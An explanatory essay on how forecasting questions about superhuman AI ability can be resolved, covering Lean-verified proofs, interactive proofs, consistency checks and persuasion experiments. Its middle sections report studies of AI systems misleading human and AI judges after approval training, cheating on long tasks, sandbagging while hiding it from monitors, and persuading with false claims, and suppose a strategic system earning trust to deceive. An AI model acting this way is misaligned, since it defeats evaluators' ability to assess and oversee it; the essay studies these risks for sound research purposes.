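A bigger risk is that the computer accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has gone unproven for centuries. But if someone who writes it in Lean accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number, the proof is trivial, and the kernel will correctly accept it. Someone who understands the mathematics must therefore read the formal statement and its definitions to confirm that they express the claimed theorem.

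A check in November 2026 shows how much work this saves. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it took up 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after confirming four things:

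- The formal statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, working from an inert export so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

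Only the first of these needed mathematical judgment, and that judgment concerned a short statement from a library that many people maintain. A question writer can copy this arrangement by naming a formal statement in the resolution criteria before anyone offers a proof, so that the system cannot influence what counts as the theorem.

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was right, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026). Alpöge himself admitted that he did not fully understand the parts Claude worked out.

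### What reviewers found in OpenAI's mathematics

OpenAI's code was less closely tied to its claims. In October 2026 the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts by one of its models. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. A sign error has since led OpenAI to retract three of the manuscripts that had no Lean code. The post also warns that in many cases nobody has yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

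theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes one of the post's main findings. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. But a resolver who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "a computer has checked the main theorem" would have been wrong about 13% of the time, even if every line of the code was valid.

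OpenAI's best-known claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must always stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that the smooth motion can break down, with both a written paper and a Lean version. The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which Clay's official statement of the problem allows, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

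In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that their arguments differ. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the result has, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

A simpler example from Bastounis and colleagues shows how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong and is negative at x = 0. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The computer was right to accept that proof, but its acceptance is not evidence that the argument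 they had submitted was valid.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. How this affects a forecasting question depends on the question's wording, because the code is strong evidence that an AI system has proved the theorem but weak evidence that the system can write a correct 166-page paper. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the paper was technically correct but had so far learned very little from it.

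Clay said within days that the problem had "apparently been settled". But its prize rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. A forecasting question that depended on the award could not resolve yes before late 2028, and might well resolve no even if the proof is valid.

In a later case, a strong prover and weaker judges divided the work almost completely. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean formalisation matched the problem, and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the members as saying "we do not claim to fully understand"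 the 1,147-page written proof, but they could still judge whether the formalisation matched the problem. Their verdict covers only the first half of the prize problem because the proof does not address the second.

Missing data can also prevent a verdict. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can break down without any outside force. They left out the numerical data needed to check a key step, so as of 22 November, nobody had been able to fully verify the claim.

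Even a perfect check doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. Alpöge says that he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis before Claude "far outpaced" him. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge kept in one of its products, and OpenAI denies that it did. The Lean files would be the same either way, so the answer has to come from records and testimony. The files also don't show how many problems the system tried and failed to solve. To measure skill instead of a single success, organisers would have to choose the problems beforehand and count the failures. The problems also have to be stated formally, which works for mathematics but for very little of strategy.

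### Asking a stronger prover the right questions

A Lean proof has to be written out in full, however long it is. In the 1980s, computer scientists discovered that a weak verifier can sometimes check a claim by reading much less, if it asks a powerful prover questions the prover cannot predict. They call this an interactive proof.

Suppose a prover claims that no relabelling of the dots in one large network of dots and lines would turn it into another. A verifier who can't check this directly can secretly choose one of the two networks at random, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which one it was. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If it is false, the shuffled copy could have come from either network, so the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes each round with probability 1/2, and passes twenty rounds with probability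 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. The verifier never has to judge an argument about the networks, so being persuasive doesn't help the prover.

The idea extends to long calculations. Let g be a polynomial in thirty variables, and suppose the prover claims to have added up its values for every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1. There are about a billion terms. In a method called the sum-check protocol, the verifier proceeds as follows:

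1. The verifier asks for the sum with the first variable left open. This is a polynomial in one variable, and its values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed total.
2. The verifier replaces that variable with a random number and asks the prover to justify the resulting sum, which now has 29 variables.
3. After thirty rounds, only a single value of g is left, and the verifier computes it directly.

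A prover who starts with a false total must send a false polynomial to pass the first test. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier draws at random from F possible numbers, the prover avoids detection with probability at most d/F in any one round and at most 30d/F over all thirty rounds. With d = 3 and F about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, that is less than one in ten quadrillion. In 1990 Adi Shamir built on this method to show that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long.

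Few skills have the structure that makes this kind of checking work. In the sum-check protocol, one lie forces the prover to tell more, and a random question will almost certainly expose them. A strategic memo can contain a hundred claims of which only one is false, perhaps a guess about how a competitor will respond. A judge who checks five at random has a 5% chance of picking the false one, and even then may not be able to tell that it is false. If the recommendation depends on that claim, it can be wrong even though the other 99 are true.

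The prover must also be able to answer whatever it is asked, which takes more than being good at the task. Stockfish can beat any human at chess without being able to prove that its moves are best. A contest tests its skill better, although an interactive proof would give more certainty about a particular position if a prover could supply one.

### Consistency checks

When nobody can check an answer, judges may still be able to check whether several answers are consistent. Fluri and colleagues tested AI systems this way in 2023 and found that a superhuman chess engine could give opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4, asked to forecast sports records, predicted that some would get worse over time, which a record can't do. An AI model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record. Noticing these errors takes no skill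 at chess, athletics or law.

Suppose a forecasting bot gives a 60% chance that a parliament will pass a bill this year and, asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100% but add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong by at least 7.5 points, whatever the right probability is. A trader could sell the bot a one-dollar contract on each outcome, collect $1.15, and pay out exactly one dollar. Paleka and Tramèr, two of the researchers from the 2023 study, later worked with others on a measure of inconsistency based on such guaranteed profits. They found that more consistent AI forecasters tended to be more accurate.

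Years before the outcomes are known, judges can check whether the system's answers to related questions agree, without considering its explanations. The organisers should ask these questions in separate sessions so that the system can't simply make its second answer agree with its first.

A failed check proves an error, but not that people would do better. The chess engine in the 2023 study was inconsistent and still superhuman. Passing a check is even weaker evidence. A bot that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and its opposite will always pass the test about the bill, even though its answers use no information about parliament. In chess, a program that only counts the pieces will always give a position and its mirror image the same value, but a decent club player will beat it.

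## How the system under test can distort the evidence

Choosing better evidence limits the influence of a system's arguments, but the system still produces the answers that testers score and often the explanations that judges read. It can mislead testers and judges as an unintended by-product of its training, or it can adapt its behaviour to the test to get a particular result. Unintended distortion should also appear in cases where testers already know the answers, but a strategic system may behave perfectly on every case it expects them to check.

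### Training on approval

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. When raters can't reliably recognise a correct answer, this process rewards answers that only look correct as well as those that are correct. Answers that only look correct may be easier to produce, so f should rise.

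Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured f before and after such training. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward based on people's judgments of similar answers and another based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more money for correct judgments.

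| Task and reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | All judgments wrong, before | All judgments wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The judges approved more of the trained models' work, although it was hardly more often correct. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness does not explain the result. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and kept to one answer where it had previously contradicted itself. Some of the wrong programs were harder to read and passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models misled people far less.

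The earlier arithmetic assumed a 30% chance that the system has the skill and that judges accept 90% of correct claims. Under those assumptions, increasing f from 41.0% to 65.1% raises the chance of a yes verdict from 56% to 73% and lowers the chance that a yes verdict is correct from 48% to 37%.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the passage. So the model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not reward it for doing so. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same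 answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They did not repeat the human study, so their work does not show how the repaired model would have affected f. The original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design.

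The human judges did accept more wrong answers, but the faults in the set-up weaken the claim that ordinary training causes this. The set-up is still relevant here because a judge of superhuman strategic advice is in much the same position as a reward model that has never seen the passage. Both have an argument and little to check it against. The comparison is imperfect, since a capable adviser would have the information that the trained model lacked.

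Other studies of approval training have mixed results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of one model's responses received the top rating. In a marketplace test, the model also made more unsupported claims and more often said true things in order to mislead (paltering). But ratings and style are only indirect evidence about f. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) looked for "faking", in which a model seems to comply with a harmful request but gives a deliberately flawed answer. It compared six publicly available models at different stages of training and found no significant increase in faking after preference training, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

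Outside the laboratory, approval has also misled a developer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become too flattering to be reliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users has encouraged products to mislead people. They doubt that the same is true of feedback from paid raters, who have instructions and more reason to check.

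### The Turing test

A system that convinces the judges without having the skill distorts the result of most tests, but in the Turing test convincing them is the task. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is which. Hernández-Orallo (2016) points out in *AI Evaluation* that Alan Turing introduced the game to answer philosophical objections to machine intelligence, and that people later mistook it for an actual test.

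In 2014 organisers from the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of the judges. Their pass mark was 30%, taken from a prediction by Turing. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and gaps in knowledge. With only 30 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 53%. Hernández-Orallo considers the result no better than those of earlier contests or even ELIZA's in the 1960s, and calls the publicity "preposterous".

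Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego obtained a much stronger result in 2025. Their judges talked to a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time.

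The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with and without the character, so the gain came from presentation. Its 73% score is also well above the 50% expected if judges were guessing, so they evidently perceived some difference between the person and the machine but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing all their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time.

Passing a Turing test shows that a system can convince judges like those in the test that it is a person, in a conversation of that length. If a forecasting question is about exactly this, the judges' verdict settles it. But a pass is weak evidence of general intelligence and almost no evidence of superhuman skill. A system with superhuman arithmetic would have to hide it to pass, because multiplying two ten-digit numbers in a second would reveal that it is a machine.

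### Graders that are themselves AI models

Organisers with thousands of answers to mark often use language models as graders. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 such graders an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation that came with the answer. With no explanation, the graders accepted 57.6% of wrong answers on average, and with a plain justification they accepted 70.3%. The share of correct answers they accepted also rose, from 76.7% to 87.4%.

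The set contained 84 correct answers and 96 wrong ones, so the correct score for the model that wrote them was 47%. The average grader would have given it 67% without explanations and 78% with them. Graders who saw explanations accepted more answers but were no better at separating right from wrong, since s − f, which measures that ability, went from 0.19 to 0.17. Organisers who monitored only the share of correct verdicts would have noticed very little, because it fell by less than two percentage points.

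Cai and colleagues also had a model write explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, including threats. These worked no better on average than plain justifications, so a filter for pushy language would miss most of the problem. Explanations taken from a different question made graders reject more answers, which suggests that the text had to support the particular answer to be persuasive. The graders were misled even on easy questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the effect. They answered 93% of these questions correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

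The averages overstate the problem for the best graders. The eight open models, all fairly small, were the most affected. Of the six commercial models, four rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, by 4 to 13 points, and the other two rejected more. One of those two, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, still accepted about a third of the wrong answers.

The system under test can also address the grader directly in its text. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) challenged AI graders after they had given a verdict. When the challenge always opposed the grader's choice and appealed to authority, agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%. Across the challenges, graders abandoned 54% of their incorrect decisions and 45% of their correct ones. In a check that balanced the direction of the challenges, agreement fell only from 63.7% to 60.5%. The one-sided challenges may be closer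 to a real dispute over a forecasting question, where the losing side objects.

### Scores that a system can exploit

A system can earn a high score without convincing anyone if it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The programs that passed a judge's simple tests in the experiment by Wen and colleagues are a mild example. Training that rewards scores can produce this behaviour even if no person or machine is trying to influence a forecast.

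METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

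Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers leave those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond its time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time) on the first count and within it on the other two. If success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of count will change the time horizon a lot.

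None of these counts is obviously right. A successful cheat doesn't show whether the model can do the task, because the model may never have tried. Counting it as a success can therefore produce a false yes, and counting it as a failure can produce a false no. Leaving out those attempts is unbiased only if the model would have done about as well on them without cheating as it did on the rest, which seems unlikely if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. A question with a 40-hour threshold could have resolved either way on METR's figures, so its criteria would have needed a rule for cheating before the test began.

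### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and it leads to a false no. A developer might want it in order to avoid regulation that applies to capable systems, or a model might underperform because of some incentive of its own. Sandbagging lowers s in the earlier probability model. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance the system has the skill, with s at 0.90 and f at 0.10. If a system with the skill hides it in a quarter of the cases where judges would have accepted it, s falls to about 0.68. The chance that the system has the skill despite a verdict of "no" then rises from 5% to 13%.

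*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reviews experiments on sandbagging. In 2025 van der Weij and colleagues showed that researchers can train models to imitate the abilities of a weaker model and to underperform selectively on questions about dangerous capabilities. Li, Phuong and Siegel had another AI system monitor models' written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. Among attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2 to 6% when the models did not know about it, and 16 to 36% when they knew and tried to hide what they were doing.

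In these experiments, the researchers instructed or trained the models to underperform. There is less evidence of models doing so on their own. Tice and colleagues told the model Mistral Large to do its best but let it find a developer's note that gave it a reason to do badly. They then added random noise to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Noise normally makes a model worse, but in two runs the score rose from 66.6% to 100% on 30 mathematics problems, which suggests that the noise disrupted the underperformance. The sample was very small, and Tice and colleagues did not establish why the model had underperformed.

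### What a judge cannot perceive

Mahran argues that no test based only on behaviour can rule out sandbagging. Mahran starts by observing that a judge can respond only to differences the judge perceives, so two cases that look identical to the judge must get the same verdict. Cases can therefore be grouped by whether they look alike to the judge, and Mahran calls this grouping a partition.

Suppose a judge receives worked solutions to problems with single-digit answers. Each solution has one of ten final digits and either valid or flawed reasoning, which makes twenty kinds of solution, but this judge reads only the final digit and so can distinguish only ten. The judge gives a system one of the solutions and asks it to return a matching one.

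- A system that confuses 8 with 3 must give the same reply to both. The judge sees the wrong digit for one of them and catches the mistake.
- A system that ignores the reasoning can return the correct digit every time.
- A system that follows the reasoning perfectly can send exactly the same replies, and the judge has no way to distinguish it from the system that ignores the reasoning.

The judge can show that a system draws every distinction the judge draws, but can never show that it draws no others. A judge who treats every failure as a sign of concealment will accuse a system that really does confuse 8 with 3 and clear one that is hiding its grasp of the reasoning.

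A second judge who reads only the reasoning would help, because the two judges together can distinguish all twenty kinds. A system that follows the reasoning can now show that it does. But if its replies still ignore the reasoning, it fails just as an honest system without the ability would, and the judges still can't tell whether it is hiding the ability or lacks it. Adding judges who overlook the same things as the first does not help.

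The same reasoning applies to claims of superhuman skill even when the system is hiding nothing. If a panel can't tell an excellent strategist's memo from a superhuman one, it must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

Mahran's proof shows that a sufficiently discerning system could imitate a weaker one perfectly, but not that any existing system can work out how to, or would choose to. It also assumes that a system always gives the same response to the same input and remembers nothing between questions. The noise experiment is consistent with the proof, because changing the weights creates a different system, which may no longer conceal anything.

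### The opinions around the panel

A panel may also consult experts, read press reports or be influenced by public opinion. A widely used system can reach experts, journalists and the public before the question closes. It can influence them without any plan to do so, since an expert who uses the system to help assess the system's work may adopt its assessment.

There is good experimental evidence that conversations with AI systems change people's minds. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite studies in which such conversations shifted political opinions, consumer choices and answers to forecasting questions. Those studies did not measure whether changing the opinions of experts or journalists would change a panel's verdict, so that step is an inference. Press coverage of the 2014 Turing test shows that weak evidence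 can spread widely, but the publicity came from people promoting the event, not from the chatbot.

The main danger is that the system influences many experts at once, leaving them no more independent than the followers of Goldman's guru. Suppose a panel votes yes if at least seven of ten experts endorse a claim, and each expert has a 30% chance of endorsing it when it is wrong. If the experts judge independently, seven or more will endorse a wrong claim only about 1% of the time. If they all rely on the same explanation from the system, and it convinces either all of them or none, they will endorse a wrong claim 30% of the time.

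### Whether judges grow warier

One objection is that people will learn to distrust persuasive systems, so f will fall again as judges gain experience. Jones and colleagues tested a version of this. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an adviser, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the student's own answer.

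Students became warier of advisers that had made mistakes. In the fifth conversation, the adviser that had always been right changed the student's answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the mixed adviser and 61% for the one that had always been wrong. But the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded some students after four errors in a row.

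The always-wrong adviser's success rate fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations, then rose to 61% in the fifth. The likely reason is that the researchers chose questions students felt confident about for the first four conversations and one they felt unsure about for the fifth. Judges of a superhuman system will usually be unsure too. A good record is also risky, because the adviser that had been right four times then persuaded students to accept a false answer 96% of the time. A strategic system could earn judges' trust by being right about claims they can check, then use that trust to mislead them about claims they can't.

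The wariness also depended on participants seeing the correct answers. In the experiments without this feedback, they followed the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, so they had not learned from experience which adviser to trust. Judges of strategic advice would rarely get this feedback in time.

Judges who become wary may not reach better verdicts. In the fifth conversation, students accepted 82% of false answers and 76% of true ones, a difference small enough to be chance. If judges like these became more suspicious, s would fall along with f. Students who had met the always-wrong version of the adviser also knew that it was often mistaken, but thought honest error about as likely as deliberate deception.

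These participants were undergraduates whose conversations lasted little more than a minute on average, with no money at stake. A panel of experts with several weeks and independent evidence might do considerably better, especially if some of them can check parts of the claim themselves.

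## When the skill in question is persuasion

A question about superhuman persuasion looks circular because the system might persuade the people who settle it. Suppose a system argues to a panel that it is more persuasive than any human, and the panel agrees. The claim may be true, or the system may have talked the panel into a false verdict. Talking the panel into a false verdict would not prove the claim, because a good human publicist might have managed it too. It would show only that the system could persuade a few people on one subject.

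A false no is harder to notice. A superhuman persuader might prefer to look ordinary, for example because regulators leave ordinary systems alone, and it could use its skill to convince the panel that it has none. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance the system has the skill, and that judges accept one wrong claim in ten. Suppose also that a system with the skill always gets the verdict it wants, and that half of such systems want a no. After a verdict of "no", there is still a 19% chance that the system is a superhuman persuader, compared with 5% for the earlier panel, which accepted 90% of correct claims.

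### Measuring changed minds

The circle breaks if the people whom the system tries to persuade are not the people who give the verdict. Organisers can recruit persuadees, people whose opinions or actions a persuader tries to change, and measure the effect:

1. Each persuadee states an opinion on a scale, say from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour).
2. A computer assigns each persuadee at random to talk with the AI system, with a human persuader, or with a partner who discusses something unrelated.
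3. Each persuadee states the opinion again, and the organisers compare the averages of the three groups.

The resolvers only have to read the averages, much as a beginner can read the score of a chess match, and they never need to talk to the system. The persuadees don't have to judge how persuasive the system is or whether it told them the truth. If a false claim raises someone's answer from 50 to 70, the rise still counts as persuasion.

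The control group, which discusses something unrelated, is necessary because answers can change without any persuasion, as some students' answers probably did in the adviser experiment by Jones and colleagues. The gap between the AI and the humans can be measured without a control, since subtracting one group's change from the other's removes whatever change would have happened anyway. But without a control nobody could tell whether the AI was twice as persuasive as the humans or only a tenth more.

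Detecting a small lead requires a large experiment. Suppose the final answers of people who start from the same opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. The organisers would need about 390 persuadees in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point lead, and about 2,800 for a 1.5-point lead.

The resolvers still have to decide whether the test was fair, and random assignment doesn't stop a system that wants a "no" from sandbagging.

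### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The persuadees were online survey participants, and nobody told them whether they were typing to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy proposals, usually for about 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information.

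The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to professionals:

- 132 laypeople whom the researchers had not selected for skill
- 87 laypeople who had got through a four-round online persuasion tournament
- 56 elite debaters, who had competed at world championships
- 43 elite debaters who had also used a coaching tool
- 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers

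Experts lost to the AI even when they chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. Each debater had held about five practice conversations before the first experiment. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. A coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at important moments.

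In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversations did. It beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points in the first experiment and still beat the coached ones by 4.1 points in the second. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it send shorter messages more slowly. It normally sent messages of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters sent about 54 words after a minute and a half. The constrained version averaged 55 words after 92 seconds, and the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points.

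The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each persuadee could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. The AI raised more partly because more people donated (6 percentage points more than with the canvassers) and partly because donors gave about 13 pence more each.

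Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this as AI being more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the lead, because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 points. If we keep the lead at 14.7 points, AI was about eleven times as effective at the low end of that interval and a little over twice as effective at the high end. A question writer who wants a minimum lead should therefore state it in points or pence.

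### What lasted, and why the AI won

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with the people whom AI and humans had tried to persuade. Among the 2,782 who answered again about the policy proposals, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 to divide, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

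AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it supplied. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the constrained version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was small enough to be due to chance. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the constraint changed speed and length together and also made the AI seem more human and less understanding.

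False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost uncorrelated with whether persuadees felt that their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). This is worrying for anyone planning to use ordinary people as judges of a persuasive system, although the persuadees had only a few minutes and no particular reason to check the claims.

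### One set of results, several verdicts

These numbers are unusually good evidence, but they don't settle whether AI is superhuman at persuasion without a definition of "superhuman". The table applies several possible criteria to the same experiments.

| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes opinions more than expert debaters do, straight after a text conversation | Lead of 6.0 points, or 4.1 after coaching | Yes |
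| AI leads every group of experts by at least 5 points | Leads of 6.0, 4.1 and 5.9 points | No |
| AI beats coached debaters at human speed and length | Lead of 0.0 points | No |
| AI gets people to give more money than professionals do | Lead of 14.7 points of a £1 bonus | Yes |
| AI still has a detectable lead on opinions five to ten months later | Lead of 1.5 points | Yes |
| AI still has a lead of at least 3 points by then | Lead of 1.5 points, at most about 2.4 | No |
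| AI beats experts face to face | Not tested | None possible yet |

A forecaster could defend any of these as the natural meaning of the question. The row on speed and length is the most contentious. Nobody slows a chess engine down to human speed before calling it superhuman, and a political campaign using AI would have no reason to limit it either. So the unconstrained lead is the better guide to how these systems can affect public opinion, but the tie is more relevant to whether AI chooses better arguments than a world-class debater.

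The experiment may also have handicapped the humans. The software blocked pasting to keep AI-written text out of their messages, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A professional with a folder of prepared answers might have kept up better. Everyone was also talking to a stranger, so the results may not apply when the persuader is someone's doctor or friend.

The researchers first published the work in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. When they revised it in November, they narrowed the title's claim to text-based dialogue. A question that copied the June title would have left forecasters unsure whether speeches and doorstep conversations counted.

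It is harder to say whether AI beats the *best* human persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who outperformed it. Their estimates suggest that skill varies little within each group, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a coached debater would have to be nearly six standard deviations above average to match the AI. But each of the 56 elite debaters held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's skill precisely. Even if the AI did beat all 56, and they were a random sample of elite debaters, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of such debaters could beat it.

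Formal debates gave a less impressive result, at least for an older model. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing the debaters' identities. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. A win rate so close to half, over only 100 debates, can't show that it was better than its opponents. It did better than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but only matched them on convincingness, evidence and originality.

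The gap between the two studies doesn't show how much AI improved, because the tasks were so different. A debater has an opponent who can point out a false claim, while participants in Hackenburg's study heard only one side unless they objected themselves. The debate raters also had to pick a winner. Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked, but someone can think a debater argued better and remain unconvinced. Whoever writes a question about persuasion should therefore specify whether anyone will argue back.

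### The man who promised to resolve no

In 2025 a writer for Manifold, the play-money trading site, tried a different test. The site had asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for writing about the dangers of AI, how to define superhuman persuasion. He suggested, not very seriously, a market whose creator would resolve it no unless an AI persuaded him to resolve it yes. The Manifold writer decided to test human persuaders first. He opened a market for June, promised to try very hard to resolve it no, and invited traders to change his mind by any means short of violence or other crimes. He gave himself an 80% chance of holding out.

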